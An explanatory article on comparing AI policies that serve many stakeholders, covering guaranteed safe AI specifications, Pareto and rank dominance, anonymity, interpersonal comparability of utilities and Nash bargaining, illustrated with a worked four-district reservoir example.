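# Comparing AI policies by sorted utilities: anonymity, Lorenz dominance and ordered weighted averages

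## Choosing one AI policy for many stakeholders

An AI system that runs a shared service, such as a water supply or a bus network, follows one policy, a rule that specifies what it does in each situation. The people who depend on the system will seldom agree on which policy is best. Sorted comparison is a family of methods for ranking policies despite that disagreement. These methods list how well each person would fare under each policy, sort each list from worst-off to best-off, and compare the sorted lists, so which person gets which outcome does not affect the ranking. Economists developed these methods to compare income distributions, and computer scientists have since adopted them for automated planning.

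The methods are relevant to AI safety because some researchers want a proof, before an AI system is deployed, that its behaviour meets a written standard. When the system serves many people, whoever writes that standard has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a group of research programmes that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, modelled on those for aircraft and nuclear plants. The paper argues that testing alone cannot supply such guarantees because testers may miss a failure. It cites ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day.

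The scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world, including any uncertainty about those changes. A safety specification formally defines which behaviour of the system is acceptable or preferred. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

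Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir. The world model would cover rainfall, inflow, downstream demand and the mechanics of the dam. The specification might limit the chance of water overtopping the dam to one in a million per year, and the verifier would try to prove that the controller meets that limit. A strict logical proof is the ideal, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges with more computing time.

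Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, then a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that acts once a day, an ε of one in 10,000 gives a lower bound of about 96 per cent over a year.

Specifications in this scheme can express more than pass or fail. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules with an ordering among them. They also allow a specification to include a numerical score, provided the score has an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and has no incentive to keep optimising indefinitely.

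Nobody has yet built the full scheme for anything like a city's water. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, put £59 million behind a programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme later stopped developing its own machine-learning capabilities because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models had improved so fast that many of the abilities it needed would soon arrive without its help. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes moving the £18 million set aside for that work into tools that let AI agents write models, specifications and proofs at scale. Applications now centre on cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million, according to ARIA's own account of the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. A planned second round for physical infrastructure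 will not go ahead, according to the same account, though Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations as possible domains.

Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents, found that specification is a neglected bottleneck. Automatic translations of ordinary language into formal statements are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation can still be valid, but it proves something nobody asked for.

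### Where stakeholders' preferences enter

Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle. That leaves open who belongs to the collective. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts all affected actors, including the general public, as stakeholders, and treats the choice of what a system optimises as one of several collective decisions in its development. In a specification, a stakeholder is a person or group whose utility the policy affects and the specification counts. Utility is a number for how well that stakeholder fares.

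Preferences can enter a specification as limits that divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable. Nuclear and aviation regulators use societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), invited research on eliciting such curves for AI. These curves satisfy anonymity because they show how many people die but not who.

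They do not determine which acceptable policy to run. Two release schedules may both keep the dam safe and every tap flowing, yet one may leave the eastern suburbs far better off than the western ones. To choose between them, the specification needs a ranking, so stakeholders' preferences enter a second time. In the same call, ARIA asked for bargaining solutions that could handle irreconcilable differences in goals and risk tolerance. It later funded a project on aggregating safety preferences through social choice, which supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). Ammann's thesis still lists preference aggregation as an open problem, especially when information about those preferences is incomplete.

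Voting is one way to rank policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts approval voting, the Borda count and other voting methods to AI policies, deriving each person's order of preference from the volumes of regions in the space of possible policies. Sorted comparison uses the utility levels themselves, which requires more information because the levels must be comparable across stakeholders.

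### Policies, utility vectors and Pareto dominance

Researchers usually model such problems as a multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (how full the reservoir is, what season it is), a set of actions (how far to open each gate), the probability p(s,a,s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each of n stakeholders at every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. An ordinary Markov decision process has the same parts but only one reward at each step.

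A policy π gives the probability π(s,a) of taking action a in state s. If the policy is deterministic, one action in each state has probability 1. Stakeholder i's value from state s onwards is today's reward plus the value of tomorrow's state, shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) [ rᵢ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s,a,s′) Vᵢ(s′) ]

Stakeholder i's utility is the average of Vᵢ over the possible starting states, and the policy's utility vector lists all n stakeholders' utilities. If no reward exceeds R and γ is below 1, the discounted total cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). Utilities therefore have an upper limit, as a safety specification requires, and one can rescale them to run from 0 to 10.

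Most work in reinforcement learning avoids vectors by combining all objectives into one number before training starts, typically a weighted sum. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, object that this assumes people know exactly how the objectives trade off, which they rarely do. In their application, planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, the objectives represent different social groups, so the weights would determine in advance whose journeys matter most.

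Without weights, the standard comparison is Pareto dominance. A policy with utility vector u Pareto-dominates a policy with vector v if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every stakeholder i and uᵢ > vᵢ for at least one. The undominated set, also called the Pareto set or Pareto front, contains the policies that no available policy dominates.

It is hard to object to preferring a policy that is better for at least one stakeholder and worse for none. This comparison uses only each stakeholder's own ranking of the policies, so rescaling one stakeholder's utilities changes nothing as long as their order stays the same. However, if everyone else prefers one policy, a single stakeholder who prefers the other is enough to leave the two unranked.

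### How fast the verdicts run out

A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Take two policies and suppose that each stakeholder's two utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, with no connection between one stakeholder and another. Ties then have probability zero, and each stakeholder prefers the first policy with probability one half. All n prefer the first with probability 2^(−n), and all n prefer the second with the same probability. One policy therefore dominates the other with probability

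2 × 2^(−n) = 2^(1−n).

That is one half for 2 stakeholders, one in eight for 4, about one in 500 for 10, and about 2 in a billion for 30.

Adding more policies does not help much. A menu of 1,000 policies contains 499,500 pairs. With 10 stakeholders, one policy would dominate the other in about 976 of those pairs on average, so dominance would still rule out some policies. With 20 stakeholders, the average is about one pair. With 30, it is 0.0009, so the chance that any policy dominates another is below one in a thousand, and the undominated set is almost surely the whole menu.

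Independence is a strong assumption, and real policies can depart from it in either direction. A well-designed policy may help everyone a little, which makes dominance more likely. Suppose each stakeholder's gain from switching policies is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, all drawn independently from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. Everyone gains exactly when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all n personal parts. By symmetry, reversing the sign leaves the distribution unchanged, so each of these n + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, and everyone gains with probability 1/(n + 1). Everyone loses with the same probability, so one policy dominates the other with probability 2/(n + 1). For 30 stakeholders this is about 6 per cent, compared with 2 in a billion under independence, but dominance still cannot rank more than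 nine pairs in ten.

When one stakeholder's gain is another's loss, dominance rules out no policy, even with only two stakeholders. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, describe a process with N successive two-way decisions, whose possible utility vectors are (x, 2^N − 1 − x) for every whole number x from 0 to 2^N − 1. One can picture prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with each decision awarding the next prize to one of the two stakeholders. The two utilities always have the same sum, so no vector dominates another. Ten decisions yield 1,024 undominated vectors, and thirty yield over a billion. If the system may also randomise, there are infinitely many.

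One of them is the vector (0, 2^N − 1), in which one party gets every prize. Pareto comparison does not rule it out, because any other policy would give that party less.

### Four districts and one reservoir

This invented example is small enough that readers can follow each comparison by hand. An AI system runs a reservoir that supplies four districts. Four policies have passed every safety limit, and each policy gives every district a utility between 0 and 10, where higher is better.

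| Policy | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

No policy here Pareto-dominates another. A is the best policy for district 1, so any switch away from A leaves that district worse off. Likewise, B is the best for district 2 and D is the best for district 3. A policy that dominated C would have to give district 4 at least 6. D is the only other policy that does, but it gives districts 1 and 2 two points less each than C does.

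Drawing lots between policies would not break the deadlock either, if each district judges a lottery by its average utility. A lottery over B, C and D gives district 1 at most 5 on average, compared with 9 under A. Lotteries cannot replace B or D either, because some district would again lose on average. A lottery replacing C could keep district 4 at 6 only by choosing D every time.

So none of the four policies is Pareto-dominated, and a specification that used only Pareto dominance would let the operator run any of them. District 2 would get a utility of 2 under one policy and 8 under another. To narrow the choice, one can sort each policy's utilities, take running sums of the sorted utilities starting from the lowest, or attach weights to the ranks. Each of these steps will remove candidates, but each requires assumptions that Pareto comparison does not. The first is that a utility of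 6 means the same thing in district 1 as in district 3.

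## Anonymity and the comparison of sorted utilities

A fifth reservoir policy, A′, has the same effects as A except that district 1 gets 2 instead of 9 and district 2 gets 9 instead of 2. Pareto dominance does not rank A and A′, because district 1 prefers A and district 2 prefers A′. Someone who cares how well the districts fare, but not which district gets which amount, would call the two policies equally good.

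The anonymity axiom turns that judgement into a general rule. For every utility vector u and every permutation π (a reshuffling of the utilities among the stakeholders),

u ~ π(u),

where ~ means "exactly as good as". The rule presupposes that the utilities share a common scale.

There are n! ways to arrange n different utilities, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This gives 24 arrangements for four districts and 3,628,800 for ten. Repeated utilities reduce the number, so policy C, which has two 6s, has only 12. Anonymity makes all arrangements of the same utilities equally good, so a single vector can represent them all. The usual choice is the sorted vector, which lists the utilities from lowest to highest.

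### Rank dominance

Sorting the four reservoir policies gives this table.

| Policy | Lowest | Second-lowest | Second-highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Let x₍ₖ₎ be the k-th lowest entry of a vector x. Then x rank-dominates y if x₍ₖ₎ ≥ y₍ₖ₎ for every rank k, with strict inequality for at least one. A is higher than B in every rank, so we can eliminate B. D also rank-dominates B, since it ties with B in two ranks and is higher in the other two. None of the remaining three, A, C and D, rank-dominates another. C has the highest minimum and the lowest maximum of the three, so it can't be ranked against A or D. D is higher than A in the lowest rank but lower in the second-lowest, so those two can't be ranked either.

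A′ has the utility vector (2, 9, 6, 5) and B has (1, 8, 5, 4), so A′ gives every district exactly one point more than B and is better by Pareto dominance. A is as good as A′ by anonymity, so A is also better than B. This argument works even if A′ is not an option available to the operator. Preferring A to B may seem odd, because switching from B to A takes district 2 from 8 down to 2, and losses of that kind to particular people are serious in their own right.

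The same reasoning covers every case of rank dominance, because x₍ₖ₎ ≥ y₍ₖ₎ for every rank k if and only if some rearrangement x′ of x satisfies x′ᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every stakeholder i.

We prove the left-to-right direction by assigning the entries of x so that the stakeholder with the lowest utility in y receives the lowest entry of x, the stakeholder with the second-lowest receives the second-lowest, and so on. Each stakeholder then has at least as much utility as in y.

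For the other direction, suppose such a rearrangement x′ exists and pick any rank k. The k stakeholders who fare worst in x′ each have at most x₍ₖ₎ in x′, and none of them has more in y. So at least k entries of y are no higher than x₍ₖ₎, which means the k-th lowest entry of y isn't either. This completes the proof.

Anyone who accepts Pareto dominance, anonymity and transitivity (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z) must therefore accept rank dominance. A specification that did not rank A above B would violate at least one of these three conditions.

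### From Suppes to Saposnik

The idea comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sought a formal principle of justice for two-person situations in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966). He asked each person to rank all the possible outcomes for both of them together, treating himself and the other person equally. For instance, a man should judge it better for a neighbour of the same economic status to receive a thousand dollars than for himself to receive fifty. One pair of outcomes is more just than another if each part is at least as good as its counterpart, either as they stand or after the two people swap positions, and the reverse does not hold.

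Suppes applied this relation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, they get a minor punishment, and if both confess, they get a heavier one. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets the maximum. The relation ranks joint silence above joint confession. It cannot compare either of them with the outcome in which one suspect goes free, because the better-off suspect does better there and the worse-off suspect does worse. Suppes admitted that such an incomplete ordering could not support an elaborate theory of action.

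Suppes also built a game that showed a problem with his own theory. The rule of conduct he derived from the relation led one player to the best of seven prizes and the other to the worst, when they could have had the third and the fourth. Suppes thought the more even outcome fairer, but his relation doesn't rank the two outcomes. It doesn't rank A and C in the reservoir example either, because C has a higher minimum and A has a higher maximum. Anonymity provides no way to trade one against the other, so ranking them requires a further assumption about inequality.

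The economist Amartya Sen took up the principle in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and economists now call it the Suppes-Sen grading principle. The name "rank dominance" comes from Saposnik's *Rank-dominance in income distributions* (1981). Saposnik considered every welfare function that depends only on people's incomes, never falls when an income rises, and ignores who has which income. He showed that one distribution is at least as high as another at every rank exactly when it scores at least as high on all of these functions.

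The result is the same if we consider only functions that add up a score for each person's income. If y is higher than x in rank j, at least n − j + 1 people have at least y₍ⱼ₎ in y, and at most n − j do in x. The number of people with at least y₍ⱼ₎ is a sum of individual scores, and it is higher in y.

In the reservoir example, someone could defend B against C by counting the districts with a utility of at least 8, since there is one under B and none under C. They could not defend B against A in this way, because no welfare function of this kind scores B higher than A.

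Any policy that survives rank comparison also survives Pareto comparison, because a policy that Pareto-dominates another also rank-dominates it. The converse usually fails. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, found that the two comparisons leave the same candidates only when the attainable distributions meet a symmetry condition he called equal opportunity. If A′ were available, Pareto dominance alone would have removed B. Reservoirs, pipes and bus routes rarely allow such swaps, since a district at the end of a long water main cannot trade places with one beside the dam. In these asymmetric cases, anonymity can remove policies that Pareto dominance would keep.

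### Permutation invariance

Permutation invariance is a weaker condition than anonymity. It requires only that relabelling the people relabels the ranking in the same way: for every permutation π, u is at least as good as v if and only if π(u) is at least as good as π(v). A rule that adds two people's utilities but counts the first person's twice fails this condition. It ranks (5, 3) above (4, 4), by 13 to 12, but when the two people are swapped, it ranks (3, 5) below (4, 4), by 11 to 12.

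Pareto dominance satisfies permutation invariance. If every stakeholder does at least as well under u as under v, that remains true after any relabelling applied to both. But it fails anonymity, because it leaves A and A′ unranked where anonymity requires a tie. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, take this as a reason to regard permutation invariance as a form of impartiality in its own right, since Pareto dominance gives nobody special consideration even though it is not anonymous.

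The difference between anonymity and permutation invariance disappears once a ranking is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of vectors or declares them tied. For a finite population, take any vector u and any permutation π. By completeness, either u is at least as good as π(u) or the reverse. Suppose the first. Permutation invariance lets us apply π to both sides, so π(u) is at least as good as π(π(u)), and so on. Repeating the same permutation eventually returns everyone to their original position, so the chain ends at u. By transitivity, π(u) is at least as good as u, so the two are tied. The reverse case works the same way.

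With infinitely many people, repeating a reshuffle may never restore the original arrangement, so this proof fails. However, Goodman (2025) proved in *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous* that permutation invariance also entails anonymity for complete rankings of infinite populations.

An operator who wants every pair of policies ranked must therefore either call A and A′ equally good or use a rule whose rankings depend on which district is which. It is consistent to treat all districts alike and still hold that A and A′ are incomparable, because district 2's gain does not make up for district 1's loss, but only if the ranking may leave some pairs of policies unranked.

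### Reasons for ignoring identity

The most common argument for anonymity is that a fair rule should not depend on names. Alone, this impartiality argument supports only permutation invariance, which Pareto dominance satisfies even though it violates anonymity. The argument supports anonymity if we also assume that the ranking is complete, or that swapping two people's utilities gives an equally good outcome.

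Equal civic standing supports something closer to that second claim. An election gives the same result if two voters exchange ballots, because each ballot counts once whoever casts it. A public water system might owe its districts the same treatment, so that 9 for one district and 2 for the other counts the same whichever district gets the 9. The argument applies only where the parties have equal standing, so it gives little reason to treat a hospital and a golf course on the same water main as interchangeable, or districts of very different sizes.

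Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, accordingly treat anonymity as optional. Their framework starts from a complete and transitive ranking and requires three axioms:

- if every agent has a lower cost under one outcome, that outcome is better;
- the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' costs under those two;
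- small errors in the costs do not overturn the ranking.

With at least three possible outcomes, these axioms guarantee that a single continuous function of the agents' costs reproduces the whole ranking, though that function may weight agents differently. Hall and colleagues consider anonymity natural where all agents have equal standing, but perhaps inappropriate where somebody has set priority levels in advance. Because their rankings are complete, anonymity is equivalent to permutation invariance, so an engineer who drops anonymity drops both and should be ready to explain why relabelling the agents changes the outcome.

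One of their examples also shows that a rule can be anonymous in one quantity and not in another. When a power grid cannot absorb all the electricity from household solar panels, the operator must cut some households back. One rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of the power accepted from each household, which is equivalent to maximising the product. This rule is anonymous in accepted power but not in lost power. Suppose two households can produce 10 units and 2 units. Cutting one unit from the larger producer leaves 9 and 2, with a product of 18, while cutting it from the smaller leaves 10 and 1, with a product of 10. The rule therefore cuts the larger producer, although the sorted losses are the same in both cases. So whoever writes the specification determines what anonymity means by choosing which quantity to call utility.

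Another line of argument is based on what people would choose if they did not know their own place. John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance and used it to argue for looking only at the worst-off position. Saposnik observed that this amounts to everyone assuming that they will land in the lowest rank. He argued that if they think all ranks equally likely, rank dominance is the natural criterion. In a later paper, *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, Saposnik (1988) showed that rank dominance implies Pareto dominance when people maximise expected utility and are uncertain of their positions. This is because if A offers more than B in every rank, A is the better bet whatever odds a person assigns to the ranks.

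So district 2 would vote for A behind the veil, along with everyone else, but once the veil is lifted it knows that it has 8 under B and would have 2 under A. The argument persuades only those who think a choice made in ignorance should bind people who know where they live. It is easier to accept before the reservoir exists than after one district has come to rely on it.

### Infinitely many people or generations

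Anonymity and Pareto dominance never conflict for a finite list of stakeholders. Rearranging a utility vector leaves its total unchanged, so no vector can Pareto-dominate a rearrangement of itself. The two can conflict when there are infinitely many stakeholders, such as an unending series of generations, because a vector can then Pareto-dominate a rearrangement of itself.

Anonymity and Pareto dominance can contradict each other when the population is infinite. In one example, there is a person for every integer. Everyone numbered 0 or above has utility 1, and everyone below 0 has utility 0. If each person's utility moves to the person numbered one higher, person 0 drops from 1 to 0 and nobody else's utility changes. The new vector is a rearrangement of the old one, so by anonymity the two are equally good. But the old vector is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, so by Pareto dominance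 it is strictly better.

A natural weaker requirement is indifference only to finite permutations, which move finitely many people. These cannot produce the contradiction, because the people who move form a finite group whose total utility is unchanged. *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams* (Adachi, Cato and Kamaga, 2010) studies how far anonymity can be extended beyond this. The limit is cyclic permutations, in which every person belongs to a finite loop and so returns to their starting place after finitely many repetitions. A permutation is cyclic exactly when applying it to a utility vector never yields a Pareto improvement.

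Even so, a transitive ranking cannot be indifferent to all cyclic permutations at once. One reflection of the line of people swaps person k with person −k, and another swaps person k with person 1 − k. Each only swaps pairs, but doing the first and then the second shifts everybody by one place. A transitive ranking that is indifferent to both reflections must therefore be indifferent to the shift, which leads to the same contradiction as before. Adachi and colleagues showed that a ranking can be indifferent to every cyclic permutation if it need not be fully transitive, for instance if only its strict preferences must be transitive.

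Finite anonymity also has a drawback. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both finite anonymity and Pareto dominance, but nobody can write such a ranking down. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* shows that its existence depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Any ranking that satisfies both conditions and is explicit enough to put into a specification will therefore leave some pairs undecided.

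In an infinite population, no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both permutation invariance and Pareto dominance. Goodman and Lederman give a short argument for this, which they credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Take two infinite groups with no members in common. One policy gives utility 1 to the first group and 0 to everyone else, and a rival policy does the same for the second group. A relabelling can exchange the groups, so a complete, permutation-invariant ranking must declare a tie. Now change the first policy so that one member of the first group gets 0 instead of 1. Infinitely many members still get 1, so the changed policy also ties with the rival. By transitivity, the original and changed policies tie with each other, but Pareto dominance ranks the original higher.

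Goodman and Lederman respond by giving up completeness. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* argues instead that anyone who is rational and wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. A familiar way of doing that is to discount the utilities of later generations. This yields a complete ranking that respects Pareto dominance but violates even finite anonymity, since a utility of 9 counts for more the earlier it comes.

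Others keep full anonymity and weaken Pareto dominance. *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* defends this by arguing that there is no natural way to match the people in one future with the people in another when policies lead to generations of different sizes. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, constructed a numerical welfare function that is unchanged by any permutation and rises whenever no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. Their construction works if utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 10. No such function exists on a continuous scale from 0 to 10, even if it only has to be unchanged by finite permutations.

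## What it takes to put different people's utilities on one scale

Suppose district 2's utilities in the reservoir example had been scored out of 20 and the other districts' out of 10. Every number for district 2 would double, changing policy A's utility vector from (9, 2, 6, 5) to (9, 4, 6, 5) and C's from (5, 6, 4, 6) to (5, 12, 4, 6). Sorted, A becomes 4, 5, 6, 9 and C becomes 4, 5, 6, 12, so C now rank-dominates A, which it did not before. B is also no longer ruled out, because its highest entry rises to 16, more than any other policy's. But district 2 still ranks the policies B, C, D, A, and its water supply has not changed.

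If every district may have its own scale, a verdict can even reverse. Suppose A is rescored as (6, 0, 4, 2) and B as (5, 7, 3, 1). Each district still prefers the same policy as before, but B is now one point higher than A at every rank. For any two policies on which stakeholders disagree, some choice of scales puts the first ahead at every rank, and another choice puts the second ahead. So if the numbers represent only each district's own preferences, rank dominance cannot settle any comparison that Pareto dominance leaves open.

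### Levels, differences and harmless changes of scale

Economists separate information from convention in utility numbers by asking which changes to the numbers would lose no information. Building on work by Amartya Sen, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) turned each possible answer into an invariance axiom in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Each axiom requires the ranking of policies to stay the same under all the changes that answer allows. When more comparisons between utilities are meaningful, fewer changes preserve all the information.

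| What is comparable between people | Harmless changes | Rankings that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | uᵢ becomes φᵢ(uᵢ), with a separate increasing function for each person | Pareto dominance |
| Levels | uᵢ becomes φ(uᵢ), with one increasing function for everyone | Rank dominance, leximin |
| Differences | uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βuᵢ, with separate shifts and a common unit β > 0 | The plain sum |
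| Levels and differences | uᵢ becomes α + βuᵢ, with a common shift and a common unit | Lorenz dominance, ordered weighted averages, and all of the above |

Leximin ranks policies by their lowest utility, with higher being better, and breaks ties by moving up to the next rank. Like rank dominance, it depends only on which of two levels is higher, so applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities cannot change the ranking. The plain sum doesn't require comparing levels, because adding a different constant to each person's utility changes every policy's sum by the same amount and leaves the differences between sums unchanged.

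Lorenz vectors, which add up the sorted utilities starting from the lowest, and ordered weighted averages (OWAs), which attach weights to the ranks, require both kinds of comparison. If we add 5 to all of district 2's utilities, A's total stays one point ahead of C's, but A's lowest utility rises from 2 to 5 while C's remains 4. A method that gives extra weight to the worst-off may therefore rank A and C differently after the change.

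Taking the square root of every utility in the original numbers preserves all comparisons of levels, but it changes how the running totals compare. Before the change, A's running totals were 2, 7, 13, 22 and C's were 4, 9, 15, 21, so neither policy was ahead throughout. Afterwards, C is ahead throughout, with a final total of 9.14 against A's 9.10.

### What the classical theorems allow

If utilities cannot be compared between people at all, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Suppose a method always produces a complete ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two policies using only people's preferences between those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that, with three or more policies, any such method must follow the preferences of one fixed person. Knowing how strongly each person feels does not help if strengths cannot be compared between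 people. When comparing two policies, the method can use only one difference in utility per person, and judging whether that difference is large for that person would require a third policy.

d'Aspremont and Gevers kept independence, added anonymity and the Pareto principle, and asked what becomes possible with more information. If differences are comparable and levels are not, the only remaining method is to add up the utilities.

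The proof works by repeated subtraction. C and D both total 21, and their sorted vectors are (4, 5, 6, 6) and (3, 4, 6, 8). Subtracting the smaller entry at each rank from both vectors leaves (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). This only shifts origins, so it cannot affect the ranking. Sorting and subtracting again leaves (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which anonymity makes equally good. C and D must therefore tie, as must any two vectors with equal totals. If one vector has a higher total, lowering everyone's utility in it equally until the totals match produces a tie. The original is better than the lowered version by the Pareto principle, so the vector with the higher total is better.

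If only utility levels can be compared across people, applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities must leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose that, for two people, (4, 6) is better than (2, 9). An increasing function can send 2 to 3.99, leave 4 alone, and send 6 to 4.01 and 9 to 1,000. So (4, 4.01) must be better than (3.99, 1,000), and any gain to the worse-off person outweighs any loss to the better-off one. If (2, 9) is better, the better-off person has the same absolute priority. A tie is impossible, because (2, 9) would then also tie with (4, 5), and the Pareto principle ranks (4, 6) above (4, 5).

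*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) summarises the results for larger groups. Roberts proved in 1980 that a complete ranking based only on utility levels must follow one person's utility in each outcome, where the rule may pick that person by name, by rank or by both. Louis Gevers showed in 1979 that an anonymous rule can pick the person only by rank, for example by always following the median. If people with lower utility must also get at least as much weight as those with higher utility, the rule must follow the lowest utility.

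To derive leximin, d'Aspremont and Gevers required that people who are indifferent between all the policies not influence the ranking, and they excluded the mirror-image rule, which compares the best-off people first. Peter Hammond's 1976 derivation does not restrict information. When two people disagree about two policies and everyone else is indifferent, his equity axiom requires the ranking to follow the preference of whoever is worse off under both. Together with anonymity, independence and the Pareto principle, this axiom implies leximin.

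Rank dominance avoids choosing a single rank because it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. It prefers one policy to another only when no single-rank rule prefers the other. A specification that must rank every pair needs more information to avoid that choice. It can use an OWA if differences in utility, as well as levels, are comparable between people. Roberts finds even this restrictive. If (10, 10) is as good as (8, 14), then it must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), because changing the scale should not affect the ranking. Aversion to inequality therefore cannot grow as the gap widens.

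Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that these theorems treat real changes in welfare as if they were changes of scale. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of (40, 70) and another gives (50, 50). A planner compares total utility when everyone has at least 25, and otherwise compares the worst-off person under each policy, so the planner chooses the first policy. If everyone's welfare really halves, the utilities become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the planner chooses the second. Halving the unit of measurement then restores the original numbers. A framework that uses only the numbers must now choose the first policy again, although everyone is still half as well off as before.

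Their remedy is to record the scale along with the numbers. Once the specification defines what a 25 means, the planner's rule is consistent, and invariance only requires the threshold to change from 25 to 50 when the unit is halved. A safety specification that sets minimum levels of service needs to record its scale in this way. Someone who can state what the numbers mean also has more rules to choose from than the theorems appear to allow.

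### Multiplying gains instead of comparing them

The Nash bargaining product, which John Nash introduced in 1950, needs no common unit. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, and multiplies everyone's gains over it:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where dᵢ is stakeholder i's utility at the fallback. If the fallback gives every district 0, C scores 5 × 6 × 4 × 6 = 720, D scores 576, A 540 and B 160. Doubling district 2's numbers doubles all four products and leaves the order alone. Shifting a district's numbers has no effect either, since its fallback shifts too.

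Taking logarithms turns the product of people's gains into a sum, and rescaling one person's gains then only adds a constant to that person's logarithms. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) uses this to show that, for positive gains, ranking by the product is the only continuous, anonymous ranking that respects the Pareto principle and does not change when each person's gains are rescaled separately.

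In exchange, the specification needs a fallback, and the ranking can depend heavily on it. If district 3 could get a utility of 3 from its own wells, D would score 360, A 270, C 180 and B 64. C would drop from first to third because its gain for district 3 would shrink from 4 to 1. The product also cannot rank policies that leave anyone at or below the fallback.

### Normalising each person's range

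Sorted comparison still needs a common scale, and one way to make one is to give each person's worst available policy a 0 and their best a 1. Every other utility becomes

(uᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) showed that summing these normalised utilities is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extended the approach to people who disagree about probabilities, by also averaging their beliefs.

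In the reservoir example, D has the highest normalised total, 2.58, followed by C with 2.17, A with 2 and B with 1.25. C also rank-dominates A, since C's sorted vector is (0, 0.5, 0.67, 1) and A's is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1).

Adding a policy E with utilities (1, 2, 0, 4) changes both the winner and the sorted comparison, even though no district prefers E to any other policy. E extends district 3's range from 4–8 to 0–8. On the new scale, district 3's utility under C rises from 0 to 0.5, while its utility under D remains 1. C's total becomes 2.67 and overtakes D's. C also stops rank-dominating A, because A's third-lowest entry is now 0.75 and C's is 0.67.

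Arrow raised this objection, and Dhillon and Mertens accept that independence must be given up. They keep a weaker condition, under which adding a policy cannot change how the existing ones rank if lotteries over them could already produce its utilities. The condition does not apply to E, because no lottery over the other policies gives district 3 a utility below 4.

One repair is to take the ranges only from policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) does. E would then not affect the ranges, although a new undominated policy still could. Another repair is to fix a reference set of outcomes in advance, as Yves Sprumont proposed in 2019. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that his axioms do not determine what belongs in that set, so whoever writes the specification has to decide. But once the set is fixed, the operator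 cannot change the scale by adding options.

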